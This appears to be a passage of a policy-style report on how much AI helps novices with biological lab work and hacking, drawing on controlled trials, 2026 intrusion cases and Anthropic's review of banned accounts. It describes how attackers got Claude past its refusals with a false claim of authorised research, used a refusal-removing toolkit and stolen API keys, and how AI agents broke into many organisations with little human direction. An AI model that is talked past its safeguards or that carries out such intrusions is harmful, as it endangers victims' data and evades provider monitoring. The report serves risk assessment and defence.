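A much smaller trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), had similar problems. It recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The volunteers had to insert a gene into bacteria so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, the harmless protein from which the body makes insulin. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

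On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had finished, and chemical tests confirmed the protein for three of those with AI and two of those without. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large about one time in four. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot can't show how a person working alone would have done.

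The researchers' observations are more useful than their totals. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which kept telling people to press a red button on machines without one. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, although its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that instructions for operating laboratory equipment could be a good place for safeguards, because novices depend on them so much.

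### Novices at a computer

The results look very different when the work is entirely digital. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with many of the same models as the Active Site trial. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, which produces data for training and testing models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, switching between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program and had a background in science or engineering. Most of them did one longer task of up to 13 hours, either with AI or without it.

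After adjusting for differences between people and questions, Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, about three and a half times the level without AI. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and Chan and colleagues repeat the figure. But 4.16 is the ratio of the odds with AI to the odds without it, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The effect is still large, and the 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, leaves little doubt that AI helped.

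Novices with AI also beat experts who worked without it on three of the four tests where Zhang and colleagues could compare them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus research, novices scored 5 per cent alone and 28 per cent with AI, while experts scored 22 per cent. On a test of molecular biology, experts scored 33 per cent and novices with AI scored 25 per cent. The comparison probably favours the novices, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

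Even with AI, novices got most of the virology questions wrong, and they often did not realise it. When they said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. Confident mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because a single one can waste a week's work.

AI made no difference in one set of tasks, where participants had to design part of a virus experiment. Those with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it 58 per cent. Everyone had been given the paper that described the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left little for AI to add. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right information, and people who already have it would gain less. The test was flawed, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

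The models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49 per cent, almost twice the score of novices with AI. Many participants checked the models' answers or compared several models, but they could not always tell which answer was right. Those who deferred to the AI more tended to do better. Uplift could therefore rise as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

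### From answers to plans and laboratory work

In a laboratory, novices have to notice that something is wrong and work out what to ask before a model can help. They then have to judge the answer and carry it out by hand. Written tests supply the question, and they measure some of that judgement but none of the manual skill.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked 527 people with little or no relevant education to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack in an imagined scenario. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased AI model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI graded them, and nobody carried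 out any of the plans.

The researchers found what they call material uplift only for radiological weapons. In biology they found none, even though the experts judged the model's teaching as good as a specialist's in 19 per cent of cases. In chemistry that figure was 69 per cent, but the technical quality of the plans still did not improve materially. Some of the benefit of good answers was evidently lost at the planning stage, before any laboratory work.

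In the study, AI's help counted as material uplift only if it raised a score by at least a tenth of the score's range, by more than chance would explain, and did so both for people starting from nothing and for people revising a plan. After the study, Amazon added safeguards to the model, and in a repeat test it no longer crossed the threshold for radiological weapons.

Robots may eventually reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. In one test from *ABC-Bench (2026)*, a set of biology tasks for AI agents, an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA. Joining DNA is one part of the cloning that most Active Site participants failed. A novice would still need access to such a robot and have to prepare its materials, so for now automation is more likely to help someone who already works in a well-equipped laboratory.

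### A controlled trial in hacking

Hacking requires no laboratory skill, and a controlled trial published in November 2026 found a much larger effect. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired 40 people by their experience of this work and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. Those with AI used Claude Code, a coding agent, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused such work.

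Participants earned points for each weakness they demonstrated, with more points for serious ones. The average score was 66 with AI and 27 without, and the person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, though the highest score, 158, came from someone working without AI. All 40 participants broke into the outer part of the network, which was open to the internet, but only 13 of the 20 with AI and three of the 20 without found weaknesses in the internal network behind it.

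The researchers also let the agent attack the network once by itself. It scored 76, more than the average person with AI, but never got into the internal network. On this evidence, the human partner helped the attack get much further but added little to the number of weaknesses found. In nearly half of their 1,131 interventions, people told the agent what to do next. An investigator might therefore still learn something about an attacker from how far an attack gets, though less as models improve. A single run with one fairly cheap model is weak evidence, and Mythos Preview needed no human help in the simulated company attacks it completed.

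AI also made people less careful about which systems they attacked. Of the 20 participants with AI, 15 went beyond the list of systems the researchers had allowed them to test, 505 times in total. Two of those without AI did so, eight times in total. Criminals have no such list, but probing so many unnecessary systems could give defenders more chances to notice an intruder.

Yu and colleagues believe theirs is the first systematic study of how AI changes human penetration testing. Because they matched people by experience, their results apply to people with some experience. Complete beginners might gain more because they have more to learn from AI, or less because they may be worse at steering an agent once it gets stuck.

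### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics of the Active Site trial think it tested the wrong people. Like Chan and colleagues, they think people with some training may gain more from AI than complete beginners, and they worry most about someone with a biology degree who lacks only one or two skills. If trained people benefit first, a trial that shows novices succeeding would come too late as a warning.

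The trial's results partly support this objection, since a trained person could have caught many of the errors that held novices back. The hacking trial also shows that people with relevant experience can gain a great deal from AI. In the Active Site trial, however, participants with more biology experience did not benefit more from AI in cell culture. This is only weak evidence against the critics, because nearly everyone in the trial had very little experience.

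A common reply is that novices far outnumber experts. The United States has about 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have doctorates in biology. If the same share of each group wanted to commit mass murder, there would be about 1,500 dangerous novices for every dangerous expert. Novices would then be the greater threat unless their chance of success was less than one 1,500th of an expert's. A trial with 153 people cannot measure a chance that small. The share probably differs between the groups, however, and experts who intend harm may be able to cause much more of it.

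One of the trial's co-authors gives a different reply in a post for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do this work without AI. The trial measured that baseline, so a 15-point increase in a later trial, for example, would be much easier to interpret. This is a good reason to have started with novices, but not to study only novices, and the co-author also calls for pilot trials with experts to begin.

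Trials with experts are harder to run, partly because experts differ from one another more than novices with no laboratory experience do. Two experts may have spent ten years on different problems. Researchers could account for these differences by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, and comparing the two results. They would still have to decide what counts as success on a problem nobody has solved before, and supervise work that could itself be dangerous.

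### How well the results apply to newer models

According to METR's post, the evidence also goes out of date quickly. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of concentrated work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model still predict what people can do.

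By December 2026, all the models in the Active Site, Scale AI and Los Alamos studies were more than a year old. The weakness most likely to have changed in newer models is in cloning, where participants needed correct DNA sequences and the tested models often supplied wrong ones. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents now design DNA fragments better than the typical expert.

In the Active Site trial, 14 people in the AI group produced virus, but only four of them also completed the cloning. If better advice had enabled all 14 to do so, the completion rate would have been 18 per cent instead of 5. That assumption is generous, because some may have failed through poor technique. For the rate to go much beyond 18 per cent, AI would also have to help more people produce the virus, which most participants failed to do even after succeeding at cell culture.

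No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. In November, the AI company Reflection released its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. One group used Reflection's model, Beam, and the other used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Comparing the groups can show whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from AI that people already have, but not how much either model helps beyond the internet alone, because nobody worked without AI. The trial also did not test whether any of the plans would work. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are still at an early stage.

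## Case reports of break-ins by people with little skill

Case reports cover people who chose to commit a crime, whereas controlled trials test what volunteers can do with AI. Several reports from 2026 rest on unusually detailed evidence because AI agents keep logs of their work. Investigators who recovered those logs could read the attacker's instructions and what the agent did in response. The cases show how far attackers got and how investigators found them, but they cannot be used to measure uplift.

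### Nine Mexican government agencies

Investigators have not identified the person who breached nine Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli firm, recovered material from the attacker's servers in February 2026. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a digest of Gambit's technical report, dates the preparation to November 2025, about a month before the main break-ins began. By the time they started, the attacker had set up an organised project and written instructions for the AI.

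Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did most of the hands-on work and generated about three quarters of the commands run on victims' machines. It refused at first. The attacker claimed to be doing authorised security research and, when that only partly worked, found a way to carry the false story from one session to the next. About 40 minutes after the first refusal, the attacker was running code on a live server at the federal tax authority. At one point Claude revised an attack script eight times in seven minutes. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, it still objected to some later requests and declined to make certain tools.

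The attacker used a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to process data from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers and produce 2,597 reports on them. The attacker then used the model's findings to set new tasks for Claude, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). SOCRadar's analysts think this range of work would normally have taken several people.

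It is hard to tell how much the attacker could have done alone. Hayadan's *Artificial intelligence helped amateur hackers break into government servers in Mexico* reports that the attacker admitted to Claude that they did not understand an internal login system, and that Claude wrote them a detailed guide with diagrams. But the careful preparation suggests that the attacker already knew how to organise an intrusion. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) also reports that the attacker combined manual techniques with the AI's work.

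The clearest evidence of a gap in the attacker's knowledge comes from the water utility in Monterrey. Dragos, an industrial security firm, examined more than 350 files from that part of the campaign. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, found that the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of the systems that control physical equipment and had not set out to attack them. Within hours of entering the office network, Claude identified a server connected to those systems as an important target, one the attacker would probably have missed. It then tried a long list of passwords, but none worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the controls.

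SOCRadar's agency-by-agency list of the stolen data includes 195 million taxpayer records, 15.5 million vehicle records and the records of 17,000 domestic violence victims in the state of Jalisco. The attacker also built a live connection to the tax authority's data and a system that used it to forge tax certificates. Gambit expected recovery to take weeks to months.

Several of these figures are uncertain. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the 195 million taxpayer records presumably include companies, duplicates and people who have died. SOCRadar reports about 220 million civil records from Mexico City's registry, while Gambit gives 295 million in a statement in Live Science's article. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* repeats an earlier count of ten agencies and a financial institution. SOCRadar and Check Point Research also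 describe a single attacker, while Live Science describes a small group.

According to SC Media, two of the named victims, the tax authority and the electoral institute, have dismissed the reported breach. Public bodies have reasons to deny losing citizens' data, but Dragos's work does little to settle what happened at the tax authority, the source of the largest figure in the case, because Dragos concentrated on the water utility.

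If Gambit is right about the scale, the case badly weakens the assumption that serious attacks need many people. Dragos also found no overlap between the attacker and any group it tracks. The assumption about time held up better, because roughly three months passed between the first preparations and the last break-ins, which would have been long enough for someone to notice.

### Two suspects with little apparent training

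The attacker who breached 14 organisations with vague requests was much easier to identify. He ran his agents on a third party's server. The server's owner discovered the malicious activity, copied his entire working directory and gave it to OALABS, a security research group, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*. The files included his CV, with his full name and education, and an IP address in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

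OALABS concluded that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had supplied much of the technical ability the attacker seemed to lack. He mainly chose what he wanted and phrased requests so that the agents would carry them out. He got past most of their safeguards easily.

He does not seem to have made any money. OALABS found no evidence that he sold the data or tried to extort his victims, although he may have lost his server before he could. Some of Murray and colleagues' specialists thought newcomers to ransomware would need criminal contacts, which an agent that can break into a company does not provide.

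This case directly challenges the sophistication signal, because 14 successful intrusions would normally suggest a competent criminal. The evidence that he lacked skill is good but not conclusive. His vague requests show that he left the work to the agents, but an expert in a hurry might do the same. Leaving a CV among the stolen files looks more like inexperience, but capable criminals can be careless too. Anthropic describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys, but exposed the address of one of his own servers and left public traces inside a victim's systems.

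In Seoul, a 32-year-old with no IT background is accused of breaking into about 90 hospitals, schools and companies. If the accusation is correct, anyone who looked for technical training as a warning sign would have missed this suspect. The lack of an IT background is a biographical fact, so it is better evidence of low skill than a guess based on how someone writes to a chatbot. But many capable hackers have no formal training. To show that AI made the suspect more capable, investigators would need the kind of record OALABS had, which separates a suspect's work from the AI's.

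### More than 100 company websites

In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge, searched for Cairn control panels that hackers had left open to the internet. Cairn is a free platform that coordinates AI agents as they work towards a goal. Such software, known as scaffolding, lets a model chain steps together, keep records and run other tools. Fagerland found about two dozen installations in malicious use and could watch the agents at work. The most active installation belonged to the Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents broke into more than 100 company websites.

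The hacker's standing instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The campaign started on 25 September, and by mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Claims Journal reports that a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the AI use cost roughly $5,000 in total, or about $50 per successful break-in.

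About 8 per cent of the attempts succeeded, at an average cost of about $4 per site tried. The successful break-ins alone took around 2,300 hours of work in three weeks, so the agents must have been working on four or five of them at once, on average, in addition to the failed attempts. At the same pace, one person working 40 hours a week would have needed more than a year for the successful ones. The $5,000 leaves out servers and setup time, but the cost per site is still low enough to change which targets are worth attacking. Anthropic similarly argues from its own cases that AI lowers the attacker's costs while leaving the potential payoff about the same, so targets that were once barely worth the effort become attractive.

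The agents were also persistent. After finding no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for related systems and found a subtle flaw in a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. This impressed Fagerland, who has worked in the field for nearly three decades. The attacker in the firewall campaign, by contrast, had given up whenever a target was properly defended.

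It is much less clear that this hacker had little skill, or was even one person. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), which Fagerland published under his first name, refers to the operation as a group. The group ran 14 of the open panels and seems to have used an automated system to supply them with tasks. A typical task covered shopping sites with a set level of traffic, and software had already checked that each site would accept an order. Somebody designed that system, perhaps with AI's help, and the instructions may have been short because the preparation was good.

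The case is therefore stronger evidence about scale than about skill. Whether one person or several ran the campaign, 1,200 targets in three weeks would once have suggested a large organisation. Sophistication is also a weaker signal here, because a defender who studied the attack on that control panel would have seen the agents' ability rather than the hacker's.

The victims' losses are mostly unknown. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attackers had entered a separate site that held only product support information. Two smaller businesses also confirmed a breach, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a supplier's website. The other victims listed in the panels did not reply to Reuters. Most of the 100 were therefore counted from the agents' records, and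 an agent can be wrong about whether it has succeeded.

### Four more attackers

Four other cases from 2026 broadly fit the same pattern, though the attackers' skill varied widely. AWS's report on the 600 firewalls describes the first. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* recounts the second, drawn from an investigation that the security firm SOCRadar published in November. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) covers the third, which involves one of the teenagers arrested in Japan. The fourth involves the French-speaking activist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029.

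| Attacker | Apparent skill | Reach | Reported result | Main evidence | Assumption it weakens most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking person or very small group | Low to medium | More than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, in about five weeks | Stolen credentials; no ransomware reported | AWS's investigation; files on the attacker's open server | Skilled-looking tools mean a well-resourced attacker |
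| French-speaking operator | Low | More than 50 targets in nine days | About 10 gigabytes of stolen data | Files on the attacker's open server | Skilled-looking tools mean a well-resourced attacker |
| 15-year-old student in Japan | Self-taught programmer | One entertainment company | 46,812 accounts deleted, according to the allegations | Arrest and confession | Dangerous people have ties to known groups |
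| GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist | Able to build custom tools | 42 targets, at least 14 of them entered | 12 to 26 gigabytes of stolen data; a searchable site that exposed individuals | Anthropic's monitoring | Serious attacks need many people |

Over nine days, the French-speaking operator in SOCRadar's investigation typed 1,801 orders in misspelled French, about 200 a day, and his agent sent 5,779 requests to its model. The agent wrote the attack tools. When a defence blocked it, it rewrote the tools or changed tactics without waiting for an order. The agent ran on a toolkit that removes a model's safety refusals, and only 41 refusals got through.

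SOCRadar examined 14 of the targets closely. The agent fully breached two, partly breached three, and only gathered information on five. The other four resisted. The stolen data Faisal describes came mainly from an insurer and more than 13 Belgian municipalities, although his headline mentions banks. A cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 attack scripts. The campaign ended on 14 November, when the model's provider cut off the agent's access.

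The Japanese student is accused of using ChatGPT to write software that attacked Bandai Namco Filmworks and disrupted its streaming service. He told the authorities that he had no grudge against the company. Investigators looking for a motive or criminal contacts might therefore have found neither. But he was already a programmer, so the case shows AI helping a skilled young person cause damage rather than turning a novice into an attacker.

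The GTG-50029 case shows how much one person can harm other people's privacy. The activist took about 140,000 records, which included users' political opinions, from a political campaign platform. Material stolen from other targets included information on party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and students' application records. The activist combined the data with tens of millions of entries from earlier leaks and published a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic says one person built the entire search platform with AI's help.

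The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid AI service. The activist therefore paid nothing for the AI, and the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Anthropic still detected it, but a provider that bans people by account would have banned the owners instead of the activist.

### Why these cases came to light

Check Point Research reports that every operation in its spring 2026 digest came to light because the attackers made security mistakes or an AI provider was monitoring its own service, and none through the victims' defences. The later cases look similar. Fagerland found open panels, SOCRadar found an open server, and the attacker in Addis Ababa left his files on a machine that someone else controlled.

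Finding cases this way probably understates attackers' average skill. Suppose that 100 skilled attackers and 100 novices use AI agents, and that 2 per cent of the skilled attackers and 20 per cent of the novices leave a server open. Investigators would find 2 skilled attackers and 20 novices, so novices would make up 91 per cent of the known cases but only half of all attackers. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity on the open panels, but he assumes that state hackers know how to lock theirs.

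The number of cases is also misleading because one Chinese-language group ran 14 of the two dozen panels that Fagerland found. He also knew to look for Cairn because a September report by Gambit had listed it among an earlier attacker's tools. When one discovery guides the search for the next, a run of similar cases can reflect where investigators are looking as well as what attackers are doing.

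These case reports almost entirely leave out attackers who got nowhere. Investigators can sometimes count the failed attempts of an attacker they have found, which is how they know that the Chinese-speaking hacker's agents failed at more than nine sites in ten. They cannot count the people who bought access to an AI model, tried to break into something and gave up. If there were thousands of those people, the typical novice would gain very little from AI, even though a few had spectacular results. For the same reason, it is impossible to tell from these reports how many additional attackers AI has created.

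Case reports also miss attackers who were careful. Check Point Research notes that people who run AI models on their own computers, or who use stolen accounts, can avoid providers' monitoring. If they also secure their servers, investigators may see the intrusion without learning that AI was involved. Case reports are therefore likely to undercount AI-assisted attacks and exaggerate the share carried out by beginners.

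Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Gambit announced $61 million in funding the week before its Mexican findings made the news, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. SOCRadar's article on the case includes a pitch for its own products. Security firms and journalists both benefit when an attack seems new. Several headlines more confidently call an attacker a novice or an amateur than the evidence supports.

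Parts of the reports still have independent support. Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, although the case was embarrassing for the company. Reuters itself reviewed the activity on the Chinese-speaking hacker's panels and got confirmation from several victims. Dragos could have used the attack on the water utility to alarm its customers, but it wrote that public discussion had sometimes exaggerated the danger and that the AI had added no new ability to attack industrial systems.

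SOCRadar presents the water utility as the victim that held out, thanks to updated software and careful handling of passwords, but Dragos found a significant compromise of the utility's office network. Both accounts can be true, since the attacker took thousands of procurement records but failed to get much further. Either account alone could mislead readers about how well ordinary defences worked.

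Skill is the hardest thing to judge from this material. Logs record what the attacker typed, which depends on how much they chose to delegate as well as what they knew. Poor spelling is almost useless as evidence of technical ability. Moments when the AI could not help and the person had to act alone are better evidence, and AWS used them to judge the firewall attacker's skill. If the agent never fails, the attacker may leave no such evidence.

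### Access and damage

Every intrusion is a crime, but the harm varies enormously. Published figures mostly count organisations, records and gigabytes, which are easier to find on an attacker's server than victims' losses. Murray and colleagues estimated in their risk model that a successful ransomware attack on a small firm causes about $0.8 million in damage. Multiplying that by the Chinese-speaking hacker's 100 break-ins would give $80 million, but one of the named victims lost control of only a product support site.

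Like the firewall attacker, several others seem to have done much less than their access allowed. The attacker in Addis Ababa had data from 14 organisations but no known buyer. The Chinese-speaking hacker's group seems to have been collecting access to online shops to make money from later. NorForge may have investigated that operation while it was still under way, so losses could still follow even though none were known in October.

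Other cases show that AI-assisted attackers can turn access into money or lasting harm. In September 2026 Gambit documented a campaign in which AI agents helped breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. The people named on GTG-50029's search site cannot make their political affiliations private again. Victims of domestic violence in Jalisco could be in danger if their records reached the wrong person. Those few records may matter more than the millions of vehicle records taken from another state, so the number of stolen records is a poor measure of harm.

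Gambit's chief strategy officer said the Mexican attacker could just as easily have deleted everything and left the systems beyond recovery. This estimate of the attacker's capability is plausible given how much control they had over some systems, but what attackers do with their access also depends on their aims. The Japanese case suggests that destruction can take less work than making a profit, because deleting accounts requires no buyer or negotiation.

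### Speed or new ability

Most of the investigators agree that the attackers used ordinary techniques. Check Point Research found that the methods all predated AI, and that AI changed their speed, their scale and the breadth of knowledge available to one person. Dragos reached a similar conclusion about the Mexican campaign, and SOCRadar wrote that AI had made existing methods faster and easier to adapt. Anthropic reported that none of the operations it investigated depended on an entirely new technique.

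A patient hacker with free tools could have carried out these attacks before AI, though probably against fewer victims. The Mexican attacker's 20 tailored exploits all targeted flaws that were already public. Every successful intrusion by the French-speaking operator relied on a weak password, outdated software, a readable secret or a system that required no login. His agent often failed against organisations that had basic protections such as a second login step.

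Sometimes a person still carries out the decisive step. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI agent chose targets, found tools and launched attacks by itself, but the confirmed results came from the attacker's manual work. Check Point Research describes an operation that compromised more than 900 systems, in which Claude mainly helped the operator maintain the attack software and decide which victims were most valuable. In cases like these, AI seems to save labour for attackers who are already skilled.

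AI can give an attacker a new ability even when the technique is already common in the field. The Mexican attacker needed Claude to explain an internal login system and to recognise the importance of an industrial server. The attacker in Addis Ababa apparently could not have written the code that his agents wrote. AI gave both attackers knowledge they lacked, as well as saving them time.

Many people with little skill could have learned to carry out such break-ins without AI, so speed and ability are partly the same thing. In the hacking trial by Yu and colleagues, far more people with AI than without it got into the internal network, but everyone had only eight hours. With eight weeks, more of the people without AI might have got in, and AI's advantage would then look like a gain in speed.

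The difference still matters to anyone trying to spot attackers early. Someone who has to spend two years learning to break into computers may ask questions on forums, make small mistakes and meet other criminals, which gives others chances to notice them. Someone who can start with an agent may skip that period. The agent leaves different evidence, in its logs and in the records of the company that runs the model, but police have less access to it than the company does.

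The French-speaking operator used the same toolkit that SOCRadar had linked to a much more skilled crew in September. Comparing their results would help separate the effect of the attacker's skill from that of the AI. If the crew did far better against similar targets, human skill would still matter a great deal, while about the same results would mean the toolkit accounted for most of their success. Attackers choose their own targets, though, so the two may not have attacked comparable organisations.

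Current evidence clearly shows that AI agents increased the speed and scale of these attacks, since no one person could have typed and run everything the agents did in the same time. The evidence that AI also gave attackers new abilities is good for attacks on poorly defended organisations, although it comes from a few people whose earlier skill nobody measured. It is weaker for well-defended targets, where the best examples are the control panel that Fagerland saw the agents attack and the previously undocumented flaw that GTG-50029 exploited. It is not clear that either attacker was a beginner.

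The attackers' failures may soon stop being a good guide to future attacks. The Mexican campaign relied partly on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Some obstacles in these cases, such as a strong password, don't depend much on how capable the attacker's model is. Others might not hold against a more capable model. The exchange that withstood 180 scripts, for example, was up against one agent over nine days.

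## What AI companies see across banned accounts

Case reports mostly describe attackers who broke into a system and left evidence. The companies that run AI models can also see people who asked for help with an attack but did not succeed, and they have enough accounts to compare skilled users with unskilled ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) makes this comparison across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It finds that a user's technical skill was a poor guide to how dangerous the account looked in other respects.

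### How Anthropic scored the accounts

Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. Guru and colleagues kept only the banned accounts with enough detail to identify what the user had tried to do, so the 832 are not a random sample of all banned accounts.

The team matched a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of known attack techniques. ATT&CK groups the techniques under 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. Someone who asked Claude to disguise a malicious program and then list the user accounts on a victim's network would have used two techniques, each under a different tactic. The team recorded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

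Each account then received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, matches with threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | A model able to help with the requested harm; use of a coding agent or a direct software connection |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Warnings from safety classifiers; investigators' view of the actual or potential consequences |

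Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, as Murray and colleagues did. Guru and colleagues added them because multiplying by zero would hide cases they wanted to catch. If a user builds working malware but investigators know of no victim, the account might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Its total score is then 60, but it would be zero if the factors were multiplied.

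That makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to examine first. But the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. An account could reach 70 without harming anyone, so a high score is closer to estimated than to realised capability.

### What the users wanted

Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Two thirds (560 of 832) used Claude to develop malware, and 84 per cent wanted help avoiding detection. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others in the same network).

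Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes an analysis of 793 accounts from the first 11 months of Anthropic's data. Verizon's analysts checked how many known malicious programs and hacking tools used each technique found in the accounts. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. The analysts concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale methods that defenders already knew how to detect. This agrees with the case reports, but comparing activity against a catalogue of known techniques is poorly suited to finding new ones.

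The 54 users who wanted help with lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. No other technique was as strongly associated with a high score. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method, since Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the techniques with the highest risk weight. Lateral movement is also an imperfect warning sign, because most of the 54 users were probably medium risk or lower. According to Verizon, fewer than 1 per cent of the 793 accounts were rated high or critical risk.

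### Skill and breadth as warning signs

To test whether skill predicts danger, Guru and colleagues subtracted the skill points from the total score and compared them with the remainder. The correlation was 0.28, which means differences in skill account for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. If both measures followed bell curves, a user with above-average skill would have about a 59 per cent chance of scoring above average on everything else, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

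The true relationship is probably stronger than that. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert who delegates everything can look like a beginner. Random errors of this kind weaken a correlation:

true correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of skill grade × reliability of remaining score)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in a measure that is real rather than error. Anthropic has not published the reliability of either measure, but if both were 0.6, the true correlation would be 0.47.

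The choice of accounts could also weaken the correlation between skill and danger. Clumsy users with no clear plan are unlikely to be banned or to leave enough detail to analyse. They would score low on both measures, so leaving them out makes the two look less closely related. Skill may therefore matter more among everyone who tries to misuse AI than among these 832 accounts. The weaker correlation is still the relevant one for an investigator sorting accounts that a company has already caught.

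Guru and colleagues also re-ranked all 832 accounts without the skill points. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. This confirms that the skill grade did not create the high-risk group. But it is weak evidence that skill is unimportant, because skill is only one of several factors in a part of the score worth 35 points, and removing a small factor rarely changes a ranking much.

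The number of techniques was no better as a guide, with a correlation of 0.27 with the risk score. The median user asked for help with 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a well-resourced, mature operation five years earlier. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

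That comparison is most relevant to the sophistication signal. A beginner with Claude now attempts almost as wide a range of techniques as an expert with Claude. But an attempted technique may not work on a defended network, and the study has no count from before AI to show how large the gap between beginners and experts used to be. Guru and colleagues also did not measure the money or staff behind each account, so the 0.28 figure does not directly test whether skill indicates resources. Their figures are good evidence against judging a Claude user by the number of techniques they attempt, but more limited evidence against judging an intruder by the quality of a successful attack.

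The choice of product did not distinguish higher-risk users either. About 80 per cent of the users misused Claude Code, but people who used only the chat window, only Claude Code or only a direct software connection had similar risk scores. Because so many used Claude Code, the other groups must have been fairly small, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

### Why orchestration matters more

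Guru and colleagues argue that the most dangerous users stand out for their orchestration, meaning they build scaffolding that lets an agent chain the stages of an attack. The agent explores a network, chooses what to try next, uses what it finds to go further and collects the data. A person sets the goal and makes a few important decisions.

Two attackers who use the same 30 techniques would look identical in ATT&CK, even if they use AI in very different ways. One might ask Claude for a tool, run it by hand, read the result and return with another question. The other might have software that passes each result straight back to an AI agent, which then picks the next step. The second attacker can work on many targets at once and doesn't need to understand every result.

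The catalogue has no entry for orchestration because each technique describes a single kind of action, such as stealing a password, while orchestration concerns who chooses the actions and how one leads to the next. All 13,873 observations fitted existing entries, so an analyst who only counted techniques would not have noticed the gap. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that span the existing ones, and Anthropic is discussing this with the organisation.

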